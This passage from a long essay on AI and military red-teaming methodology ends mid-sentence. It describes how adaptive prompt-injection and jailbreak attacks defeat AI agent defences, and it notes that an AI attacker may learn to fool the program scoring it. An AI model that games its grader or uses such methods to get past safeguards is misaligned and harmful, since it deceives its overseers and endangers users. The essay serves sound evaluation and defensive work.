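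General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a press briefing that September (transcript: US Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet but argued that Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, when it was an experiment to examine particular ideas. Large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because of real operations elsewhere. If Red had contaminated a landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed somewhere else, but Kernan's troops couldn't do either.

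He also thought the sinking was partly an artifact of the simulation. The live ships had to stay in permitted lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defences, which had been attacking civilian traffic.

These are good reasons to restart the exercise and not to treat the sinking as a forecast of a real battle. Stopping on 27 July would have wasted the time of thousands of people and left most of the ideas unexamined. Some of those ideas, such as whether a commander could plan a landing from an aircraft, could be tested without an enemy free to choose its own actions. Kernan also acknowledged that two of the four main concepts were not ready.

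The defence is weaker for the concepts that did depend on the enemy. Before the event began, DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (2002) reported that it would test the military's ability to "assure access" to the battlefield. Red planned to deny that access, but the controllers forbade much of the plan. The final report still called the event the most realistic assessment of the concepts to date. If a test's purpose changes halfway through, its organisers need to revise their claims about it.

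Kernan also said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". Van Riper wrote that he had no access to Blue's information. Still, an adaptive opponent can sometimes exploit the test itself instead of the defence. An AI attacker may learn to fool the program that scores its attacks, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

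A developer who tests against a fixed list can see the attacks before finishing the defence. A real attacker sees the finished defence before choosing the attack. Let *s*(*a*, *d*) be 1 if attack *a* beats defence *d*, and 0 if it doesn't. A test with a fixed list *L* measures

the average of *s*(*a*, *d*) over all *a* in *L*,

while an adaptive attacker succeeds if

max *s*(*a*, *d*) = 1, over all the attacks *a* that the attacker can find within the budget.

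Blocking everything on the list brings the average down to zero but may leave the maximum at 1.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including the two prompting defences discussed at the start. In the original evaluations, attackers' success rates were near zero against most of the defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% against most of them. Each attack repeated a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the promising ones to write more. The researchers ran this loop using gradients, reinforcement learning (training an AI attacker by rewarding its successes), AI-guided search and people. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, a defence that developers had trained on examples of attacks. Attackers succeeded less often against PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text, but still got past it 71% of the time.

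The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence and used different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. The figures do show that the low original rates depended on weak attackers.

Fixed attacks can be effective. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that a set of eight ready-made templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of harmful requests across five mostly older models, more than most of the automated attacks it tested. A list like that is a good way to find an unprepared model.

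### Adaptive tests and competitions in 2026

Newer models are much better at resisting old attacks, which makes the fixed test even less informative. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents that use web browsers, on 1,024 tasks each. It began with one prompt injection per task and then allowed up to 64 attempts, including the original, with revisions in response to the agent. These are the results for four of the agents:

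| Agent | Original attack succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

Someone choosing an agent by the first column would pick GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2 over Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the seven to break once the attacker could adapt. Against Sonnet 5, attackers succeeded 40.57% of the time when they only wanted to change the agent's answer, but only 7.90% of the time when they needed the agent to change something in an application.

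Adapting doesn't always help so much. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared two attacks on Gemini Flash 3.6 with its surrounding protections switched on. An existing automated attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and an adaptive attacker broke 6 within 25 queries. With numbers that small, chance could explain the difference, and a defence that holds in 74 of 80 scenarios provides some protection. But 25 queries is a modest budget compared with the 150 that the study gives its main attackers.

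AI can also improve the method of attack. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI research agents that devised attacks better than all of the 30-plus existing methods they were compared with. It argues that developers should have to withstand such attacks before anyone believes their claims. That standard seems right for a claim about the worst case, but it would be excessive for the shop. These attacks are developed with access to a model's internals, and two people with $500 a month won't have that access for the shop's agent unless it runs on an open model.

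Public competitions bring in more human ingenuity than any single red team can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

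Those percentages look reassuringly small because they count every failed experiment. Counted by scenario, contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. There were about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each had had an independent 0.5% chance, and contestants had spread them evenly, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios:

1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 0.80.

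They broke 35%. Successes probably clustered in the easier scenarios, so the simple formula for repeated tries can overestimate how much persistence helps against varied targets.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 of them succeeded. Successful attacks from such competitions soon become another fixed list, so Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat theirs with new scenarios and models. Reflection AI lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

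### Attackers who know too much

The usual objection to these tests is that the attackers have advantages real ones lack. This is partly right, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge about their own competition. Contestants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal who plants instructions in an email would have to guess both. But contestants had to succeed in a single turn, while a real attacker might be able to follow up.

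Knowing how a defence works sometimes helps an attacker less than one would expect. MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. It relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Nasr and colleagues' attacker succeeded 76% of the time without being told how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

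Limits on queries are more promising. He and colleagues point out that companies restrict how fast customers can send requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), an automated attack on Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded on 14% of requests with five queries per request and 31% with 40. Against five open models, going from ten queries to 40 raised the average success rate only from 84.4% to 86.8%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also found that a cap on attempts protected stronger models much more than weaker ones. A cap can therefore give the developer of a strong model real protection, as long as attackers can't get around it by using many stolen accounts.

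Attackers could also save queries by practising on a model they can download. The competition suggests this works poorly against the strongest models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

As for computing power, Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Only whoever finds the attack needs that computing power, and a rich attacker can sell the result to a poor one. The objection still holds for estimates of everyday losses, and even Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

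### Reporting success by budget

Much of this argument disappears if the report shows what attackers achieve at every budget, so that readers can look up the attacker they are worried about. He and colleagues define the attack success rate at budget *B* as

ASR@*B* = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(*B*),

where *n* is the number of harmful goals and *sᵢ*(*B*) is 1 if any of the first *B* tries at goal *i* succeeds. Plotting this for every *B* gives a curve.

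A single point on the curve can give the wrong answer about which attack is stronger. He et al. compared TAP, in which an AI model refines the attack, with Best-of-N, which tries random variations. Against one small open model, TAP had the higher success rate after five tries (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). The researchers count calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own AI model, because only calls to the target can get an account closed.

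Defences can change places too. Suppose the shop runs 100 test weeks against each of two versions of its agent, and each week a fresh stand-in makes up to 115 attempts, which is what the scammers can afford. These invented figures show how many of the 100 stand-ins had obtained at least one refund:

| Attempts so far | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 14 | 30 |
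| 115 | 16 | 52 |

Version 5 is better at refusing a first lie, so testers who made only ten attempts would have recommended it. But it is much worse at resisting an attacker who learns from its refusals.

The shop can turn the curve into money. *TRACE* (2026) defines the attacker's cost per success as the average effort spent on each goal, divided by the success rate. If each stand-in stops after its first refund, the average week takes about 100 attempts against version 4 and 80 against version 5. At $1 an attempt, the first refund costs

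100 / 0.16 = $625 against version 4, and 80 / 0.52 ≈ $154 against version 5.

With refunds averaging $200, only version 5 pays for itself on the first refund. The scammers would then repeat whatever worked, so later refunds would cost them less. The shop should also report how many refunds they get before it notices.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that gives less credit to a success that took more steps. The score is useful for ranking attacks, but someone has to choose how much to discount each extra step, and a patient spy would discount them less than a hurried fraudster. With the curve, readers can choose the discount themselves.

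### Rounds of attack and repair

To find out whether a defence can keep up with an adapting attacker, the owner needs more than one round. *RvB* (2026) automates such rounds with opposing AI agents, but a small company can run them by hand:

1. The owner freezes the defence and writes down the attacker's goal, budget and feedback. Some attackers and scenarios stay in reserve.
2. The red team attacks freely until it has used its budget, and records every attempt.
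3. The defenders repair the causes of the successful attacks, then check that honest users can still get what they need.
4. The same red team attacks the repaired system, with its old attacks and with new ones.
5. When the defenders are satisfied, a reserve team that they have never faced attacks the final version. The owner reports this result as the main one, and makes no more repairs before reporting it.

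The shop's red team should get only the feedback that real scammers get, so it should not see fraud scores. If the owner also wants to test the worst case, a second team can have the scores and a description of the defence, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human testers at AI companies. The difference between the two teams' results is an estimate of how much the defence depends on secrecy.

Someone other than the defenders has to be able to stop the test, because the defenders have an obvious reason to stop it when they are losing. A controller who answers to neither side could halt play when the attack reaches a limit set in the plan, such as real customers' data. If the attacker wins early, the controller should let the result stand and record it, then restore the system and begin a new phase under a separate heading, so that nobody mistakes that phase for a continuation of free play.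 If the controller bans a move, they should record the move, the reason for the ban and the conclusions it affects. In his report, Van Riper did this for nearly every restriction. He thought one-sided news coverage would have only a minor influence on the assessment, but that the loss of a thinking enemy would have a very significant one.

The defenders will get used to a red team they meet in every round. Suppose the shop repairs version 5 after several rounds against the same human testers, and the testers' success rate over a week falls from 52% to 12%. If a reserve AI attacker with the same budget succeeded about 50% of the time before the repairs and still succeeds 45% of the time after them, most of the improvement was specific to those testers. The shop can make its repairs less specific by telling the defenders what kind of weakness the red team used, but not the exact messages, and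 by changing some of the testers each round. It will also need a new reserve attacker next time, because the defenders will have studied how this one succeeded.

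## Finding what the red team missed

A red team can adapt through many rounds and still never try attacking by telephone, during the night shift, or over four months, so it can't report the weaknesses those attacks would expose. To find such gaps, the system's owner has to compare the test with something outside it, such as intelligence about real attackers, records of real misuse, or another team's findings.

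The Pentagon probably has the longest public record of comparing red teams with the enemies they imitate. Since the 2003 financial year, Congress has required DOT&E to assess cyber defences during major military exercises. DOT&E pays for red teams to play the attackers and publishes an unclassified summary each year.

### Pentagon red teams and the states they imitate

In the 2021 financial year, DOT&E compared what intelligence agencies reported about advanced attackers with what Pentagon red teams could do. *Cyber Assessment Program* lists the most frequent gaps. The red teams had too little time on the networks, too few tools, and weak tactics, techniques and procedures. Their rules of engagement were unrealistic, and nobody had planned the attacks from beginning to end as one campaign.

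Better hackers would close only part of this gap, because the organisers decide how long an exercise lasts and what the rules allow. A typical exercise or test gave the red team one or two weeks. The same report describes how the attackers who broke into commercial networks through the software company SolarWinds erased signs of their presence and kept their access for months.

Suppose a network has five hidden flaws, and a careful attacker needs 60 days on average to find each one, with the same chance of success every day. The chance of finding a given flaw within *t* days is

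1 − e^(−*t*/60),

which is about 21% for two weeks and 95% for six months. A two-week red team would expect to find one of the five, while a six-month attacker would probably find nearly all of them. The two-week team also has to hurry, which makes noise, so the defenders may catch it more often than they would catch the attacker it represents. A short exercise can therefore make both the network and its guards look better than they are.

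In 2018, DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* had already warned that tests without a fully representative threat might leave commanders and network owners with "a false sense of confidence". DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* repeated the warning a year later and reported that most red teams worked at the moderate level or below, and that none could routinely operate like an advanced state. Several teams certified by the National Security Agency had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively, which suggests that certificates, like threat reports, need an expiry date.

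Overwork was part of the problem. One Army red team took part in more than 200 events in the 2018 financial year, or almost four a week, and DOT&E found that the best teams were overbooked. Experts were leaving for commercial jobs that paid better or required less travel. DOT&E's 2023 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that the teams had lost many of their experienced and most expert operators, and that replacing them would take many years. These operators were best able to imitate an advanced state, so a headcount would understate the loss.

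DOT&E reported that the teams were also limited in how fully they could imitate advanced attackers, because intelligence on those attackers was highly classified. In 2021 and 2022, contracts with commercial cloud companies didn't let the Pentagon independently test the companies' own infrastructure, even though that infrastructure held classified military data. An AI developer could have similar gaps if its abuse investigators can't share what they know with its red team, or if its product runs on another company's servers that the team isn't allowed to attack.

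### Exercises without serious damage

Commanders often let a red team break in but don't let it damage anything important. In 2019, DOT&E found that most exercises and tests didn't allow major cyber effects, a lack of realism it had been reporting for more than a decade. In 2021, it said the usual reason was that realistic damage might spoil the exercise's other training objectives. That is a reasonable worry, and the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 had much the same one.

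If a red team does no serious damage, the defenders get no practice recovering from it, and the owner gets very little evidence about whether they could. DOT&E saw very few recoveries in 2019. Detection and recovery, when they happened at all, often took longer than the exercise. An owner who reads that a red team "got in but caused no disruption" needs to know whether the team had permission to cause any.

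About ten years after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered realistic cyber conditions in all major exercises, the 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reviewed the results. By then, most exercises included some kind of cyber attacker, and defences against low- and mid-level threats had improved. But in most exercises, the attacks were far weaker than an advanced opponent's would be. DOT&E concluded that it had only limited data on whether forces could keep working under an advanced attack.

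One workaround is a tabletop wargame, which DOT&E developed partly to show leaders the kind of damage that exercises on live networks generally don't permit. It is useful practice in making decisions, but like a white card, it provides no evidence that an attacker could cause the damage or that technicians could repair it.

### Long-running operations

DOT&E mainly addresses red teams' lack of time by letting them work on a network for months, in what it calls persistent cyber operations. The team looks around quietly, finds a way in, gains more privileges and moves to other systems. It can then wait, and hand its access to the red team that plays the enemy in a later exercise. That team therefore starts the exercise with the kind of access a patient foreign intelligence service might already have.

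DOT&E reported in 2019 that long-running operations had uncovered several critical weaknesses that nobody had previously detected, and that fixing them had reduced the risk to missions. It didn't publish a count, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement over shorter tests came from the extra time and how much from using different people.

The most ambitious published example ran for about six months in 2023. Three red teams worked across several regions to support two combined exercises, one at the Indo-Pacific command and the other at the military transport command. They used real intelligence about cyber attackers to choose specific targets. The effort addressed at least two of the gaps from 2021, the shortage of time and the lack of a coherent campaign.

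A campaign that spans several organisations can also find routes that separate tests would miss. In 2018, one red team broke into a command, which allowed another team, portraying the same enemy, to attack a second command that the first command's network trusted.

Long-running operations are still rare. DOT&E supported six in 2019. In 2021 it supported them at six commands, but planners and operators were so scarce that it called the work more "part-time" than persistent. It again counted six in 2025, although one operation may now have a broader scope.

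### The programme in 2026

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes more than 70 cyber assessment events, with some activity at every combatant command. Red teams used footholds in one part of the world to prepare attacks in another, as a real state might. Other testers carried out nine physical break-in missions and, at several facilities, found weaknesses that would have helped an attacker get into the networks. Commanders were still cautious about risky attacks during exercises but allowed controlled attacks with little impact.

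The report also says that red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there, and that they need more resources. DOT&E reported both in 2018, and attributed the difficulty partly to better defences and partly to too little time to prepare. In 2022, red teams at two or more commands couldn't break in or move around even after they were given network access. That is good news about those networks, but it doesn't show that an advanced state would have failed too.

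An owner can separate the two explanations by keeping a copy of the old system and having the new team attack it too. Suppose last year's red team succeeded in 60% of its attempts against last year's system, and this year's team succeeds in 30% against the new one. If this year's team succeeds in 40% against the old system, the fall from 60% to 40% reflects a weaker team, and the fall from 40% to 30% reflects a better defence. The Pentagon can't easily keep a copy of a whole command, but an AI developer can keep an old model and its safeguards. The new team shouldn't read last year's findings before attacking the old version.

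DOT&E's future is less certain than its March report suggests. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, wrote in August 2026 that the office's staff had been cut by more than half and that DOT&E had reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. DOT&E's report gives the number as 173 on 30 September 2025, so the size of the cut depends on the date or the method of counting.

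On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen operational security. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that two Democratic members of Congress had demanded an explanation from the defence secretary. POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the website in mid-August, and it posted its own links to them.

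These reports are good evidence that the gap has lasted, because they describe similar shortages over many years and one of them is based on a direct comparison with intelligence. The public versions don't measure the gap's size, though. DOT&E also pays for the red teams and regularly asks for more money for them, so it has a reason to emphasise what they lack. But it has also reported improvements in defences, which don't help its case for a bigger budget.

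### What AI red teams leave out

AI red teams have no public record this long. The most direct criticism is in "From Firewalls to Frontiers", where Sinha and colleagues argue that these teams often test the model alone, ignore easier routes to the same harm, and imagine threats without checking them against intelligence about real attackers.

As part of their evidence, they compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams, which they drew from an earlier review. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported exploiting the target's ordinary software, as cyber papers did. They also didn't report agreeing on scope and rules beforehand, scanning the target, or analysing its weaknesses.

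The comparison covers published research, which may differ from what companies do. Researchers have little reason to describe server scans in a paper about a new jailbreak, and companies have good reason not to publish what their own scans find. Some recent tests have also gone beyond the model. Microsoft's red team attacks whole products, and OpenAI's automated attacker has tricked a working vending machine agent. The criticism still applies to many prompt benchmarks, and to any company that presents a test of its model as a test of its product.

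A system can be unsafe even when its model is safe. Suppose the shop's agent refuses every false refund claim and every instruction hidden in an attachment. A customer could still change one digit in the URL of an order page and see another customer's address and receipt, which would be enough to claim that customer's refund. Testers who only write messages to the agent would never find this flaw, and a better language model wouldn't fix it.

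Testing a model alone can also exaggerate the danger. Sinha and colleagues point out that a secure system can contain insecure parts if it has the right controls around them. For example, a model might agree to refund $5,000, but the payment software might refuse anything over $200 without a manager's approval.

The complaint about easier routes is mainly aimed at jailbreak research, where critics object that researchers celebrate getting a model to produce text anyone could find with a web search. A fair test would compare people using the jailbroken model with people using a search engine, much as the trials with novices do. Even if information on the same subject is online, a jailbreak could still matter if the model gathers scattered facts or corrects the user's mistakes.

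One argument for keeping AI red-teaming separate from cybersecurity is that security teams have blind spots of their own. Sinha and colleagues concede much of this. They describe traditional cyber red teams as concerned mainly with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, while a chatbot may harm the mental health of the person using it. A security team might examine every server and never notice that a chatbot encourages a frightened user's delusions. AI models also fail in ways that their developers can't predict or easily explain, and many of their weaknesses have no known fix.

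This reply is a good reason to add psychologists and other specialists to the team, as Sinha and colleagues recommend when those harms are in scope, but it isn't a good reason to leave out the servers. An owner whose budget can't cover both should choose the route that the attackers in the plan are most likely to use.

### Comparing the test with real misuse

A developer with records of misuse can check its red team against them directly. It sorts both the test attempts and the real cases by how the user worked, including the language, the number of sessions, the excuse given and the tools available. It then looks for kinds of misuse that the test included rarely or not at all. Here is an example with invented figures:

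| How the user worked | Share of test attempts | Share of real misuse | Success rate in the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single message in English | 90% | 30% | 1% |
| Several sessions in English | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Any other language | 0% | 20% | Unknown |

The test's overall success rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 20%, or 2.9%. Weighting the results by real misuse instead gives

0.30 × 1% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.20 × *x* = 10.3% + 0.20*x*,

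where *x* is the unknown success rate in other languages. Since *x* could be anything from 0% to 100%, the answer lies between 10.3% and 30.3%. Even the lower figure is more than three times what the test reported. Running more of the existing tests wouldn't narrow the range, but a few hundred attempts in other languages would.

Such a comparison can show that the test left out something real attackers do, but only if that behavior appears in the records, which cover only people who got caught. The developer should therefore treat the weights as rough and watch for rare but serious cases. If one misuse case in 200 involved a skilled chemist, the small weight wouldn't justify ignoring skilled chemists.

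Language is an obvious thing to check. The attackers in the Talos logs included French and Spanish speakers, so a team that works only in English leaves out some people already known to misuse AI. Translating an English prompt list into Hausa tests whether the model also refuses the requests in Hausa, but they would still reflect an English speaker's idea of what a criminal in northern Nigeria wants. A local fraud investigator might know which payment apps people trust, which officials they fear, and which polite phrase makes a demand for money sound normal.

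The developer can estimate this gap cheaply by asking ten people who know the language and local crime to write their own attacks before they see the translated list. If 35 of their 50 ideas have no counterpart on the list, the list is missing a lot. If only three lack one, the translation may be adequate for that group, though ten people can't represent everyone who speaks the language. The developer can look for gaps in expertise the same way, with nurses, accountants or virologists in place of native speakers.

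### Failures discovered after release

Outsiders sometimes find a weakness soon after a product or defence becomes public. For example, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences with attacks that the original tests had missed. Most of those defences were research proposals, however, so the result doesn't show how often companies' own testing fails.

Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers discovered a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which patched the weakness. Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this, as Sinha and colleagues suggest, because the attack was already known.

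A case like this shows that a weakness reached the public, but not why. The company's testers may have missed it, they may have found it and been overruled, or an engineer may have introduced it after testing ended. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the first is a failure of the red team. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the dated test report, the list of risks that managers accepted, and a record of later changes to the product.

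Speed of discovery is also weaker evidence against a red team than it looks, because the public is so large. Suppose each of 20 testers has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw, and each of a million users has a chance of one in 100,000. The testers' chance of finding it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%,

while the users are almost certain to find it, with a chance above 99.99%. A tester in this example is a thousand times as likely as a user to find the flaw, and the company will probably still learn about it from a stranger. If outsiders keep finding the same type of flaw, that is better evidence of a blind spot than one quick discovery.

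Companies will hear about more of these flaws if outsiders can report them safely. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect people who do security research in good faith. A researcher who fears losing an account or being sued may tell nobody, and the company will wrongly take the lack of reports to mean its system is safe. Sinha and colleagues recommend that companies protect such researchers and let them publish after a grace period.

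### Replaying known incidents

A system's owner can use incidents to test either the system or the red team, and the two tests need different preparation. To test the system, the owner repeats the known attack as closely as possible and checks whether it still works. The test should also include close variations, since a filter may have learned to block only one wording.

To test the red team, the owner restores a version of the system that still has the flaw, then gives the original team's brief, time and tools to testers who haven't heard of the incident. If they find the flaw, that suggests the original team was unlucky or careless. If several capable teams miss it, the plan probably focused on the wrong place. An AI attacker may have learned about a published incident during training, so its developer should use unpublished incidents or change the details.

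Suppose the team rediscovers 10 of 25 past flaws. Its detection rate is 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 20% to 60%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that the team finds nearly everything. The rate applies only to flaws like those in the sample. Known flaws may have been easier to find than the ones nobody has noticed, in which case 40% is too high for flaws in general.

A replay also has to keep the conditions that made the original attack work. The SolarWinds attackers had months and concealed their tracks. Giving a red team the same tools for two weeks would test the tools without reproducing the attackers' patience.

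### A second team and the overlap estimate

An owner without good records of past incidents can hire a second red team. The second team should start with the same version of the system and the same brief, but without the first team's notes. It also helps if the teams have different backgrounds, because two groups of former colleagues who use the same tools are likely to find and miss the same things.

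The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding the flaws that team A missed, then its 30 findings are about 30% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

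The estimate is imprecise. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total slightly, to 97, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129. Subtracting the 58 known flaws leaves about 7 to 71 unseen. The owner can reasonably conclude that the teams missed some flaws, but shouldn't budget for exactly 42 repairs.

The result also depends on when two findings count as the same flaw. If reviewers match only nearly identical attacks, the overlap might fall to eight and the estimated total would rise to 150. If they match loosely and count 20 pairs, the estimate would be 60. This is a particular problem for language models, because thousands of different wordings may exploit the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating a weakness that nobody can fully fix as a class and recording each specific form of attack separately within it. Before seeing the findings, reviewers should decide whether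 to match them by class or by specific form of attack, and somebody outside both teams should do the matching.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If neither team tests the telephone line, its flaws appear on neither list. If the telephone line had another 100 flaws, the formula would still give 100, but the true total would be 200.

The estimate can also be too low when both teams have looked everywhere, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the system really has 20 easy flaws and 150 hard ones:

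| | Real flaws | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| Hard | 150 | 25 | 18 | 3 | 150 |
| All together | 170 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

The totals are the same as before, but 112 flaws remain unseen instead of 42. The easy flaws inflate the overlap, so the teams seem to have covered more of the system than they have. Estimating each group separately gives the right total in this example. In practice, the owner has to sort the flaws without knowing how hard the unseen ones are. An estimate of 150 based on an overlap of three is also unreliable.

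Dividing the work causes the opposite error. If one team tests the model and the other tests the payment software, they may have no findings in common even if they have found nearly everything, and the formula would divide by zero. Teams that plan to cooperate should therefore work independently first, then pool their findings and look for attacks that combine one team's discovery with the other's.

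The shop could easily misread its own results. Its cooperative testers listed 12 ways to get an improper refund, and the testers who played the scammers found three, all already on the list. The formula gives 12 × 3 / 3 = 12, which seems to mean that nothing is left to find. But if there were really 24 routes, all equally easy to find, the chance that three discoveries would all be among the listed 12 is

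(12/24) × (11/23) × (10/22) ≈ 11%.

The shop therefore can't rule out that it has found only half of them. Another pair of testers typing into the same chat would add a little evidence, but the shop would probably learn more from someone who telephones the staff, since its plan left out phone calls and neither group has tried them.

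## Scoring the test and stating what it shows

Suppose the shop's agent makes two mistakes in one afternoon. It swears at one tester, and it politely refunds $200 to another for a parcel that had arrived. A grader who checks the conversations against the company's content rules will record the swearing but may miss the refund, which is the only mistake real scammers would care about.

An attack should count as a success when the tester gets what the real attacker wants. The shop can check this in its payment records, which show whether it paid out money for goods the tester kept. Content rules are easier to grade, because an AI judge can compare each answer with a written policy, but grading by them can misstate whether an attack succeeded. A model can break a rule by giving a recipe that doesn't work, or obey every rule while writing the ordinary business letters a fraudster needs.

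A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a refusal test run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio had noted that an earlier model's non-refusals varied in how risky they were, so the other 17.1% isn't the success rate of people trying to build a weapon.

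OpenAI's cyber tests measure something closer to the attacker's goal. OpenAI checked whether known jailbreaks led the model to produce exploits (working ways to use a software flaw) on a benchmark, and they didn't. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

### How useful jailbroken answers are

A jailbreak can get past a refusal and still leave the attacker with a wrong answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this without asking anyone to grade bomb instructions. They took maths and biology questions with known answers, made models treat them as forbidden, and then jailbroke the models. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy lost:

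tax = (*b* − *j*) / *b*,

where *b* is the accuracy of the original model and *j* is the accuracy of the answers it gives after a jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The researchers tried eight jailbreaks, mostly on Llama 3.1 models. Some barely reduced accuracy, while others cut accuracy in maths by up to 92%. Jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting past refusals could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a test that counted only refusals would have rated them about the same.

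Developers can now take less comfort from the jailbreak tax, the loss in capability that a jailbreak causes. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

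The 7.7% probably overstates the protection, because it averages all 28 jailbreaks and an attacker would choose the best one. Most of the 28 can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers anyway. The strongest, an automated attack, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts past the classifiers on three protected models, and each model lost less than 5% of its accuracy.

Some of the jailbreak tax remains on harder tasks. Models lost more accuracy on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed recall, and in a preliminary test of a multi-step task, jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues tested only one company's models and assumed that the loss on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones. They advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. This advice is easier to believe because all four work at Anthropic, which could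 have used the tax to defend its own models.

### Help that attackers didn't already have

A correct answer may still add little if the attacker could have found it elsewhere. Suppose 100 fraudsters try to build a phishing kit using search engines, existing kits and other AI models, and 30 succeed. When they can also use a jailbroken model, 36 succeed. The jailbroken model raises the success rate by only 6 percentage points, even if it answered nearly every question.

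Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for trials that measure this difference directly, like those with biology novices. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model, with the biological classifiers switched off, scored about 61% on a virology test where experts averaged around 22%. SecureBio cautions that such scores exclude refused questions and don't measure the help users can get when the safeguards are on.

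Measuring extra help also has a drawback, because the result depends on which alternatives are available. If a free model improves and 35 of the fraudsters now succeed without the developer's model, the extra help from the developer's model may fall to one point even though that model hasn't changed. Every developer could then excuse weak safeguards by pointing to other developers' models. The report should therefore give the success rates with and without the model, and state which alternatives the testers used and when.

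### No successes in 300 attempts

Testers often report that they tried hard and nothing worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one test in 20 would come out this clean. The rate could be far lower, but the test can't rule out 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 500 times succeeds at least once with probability

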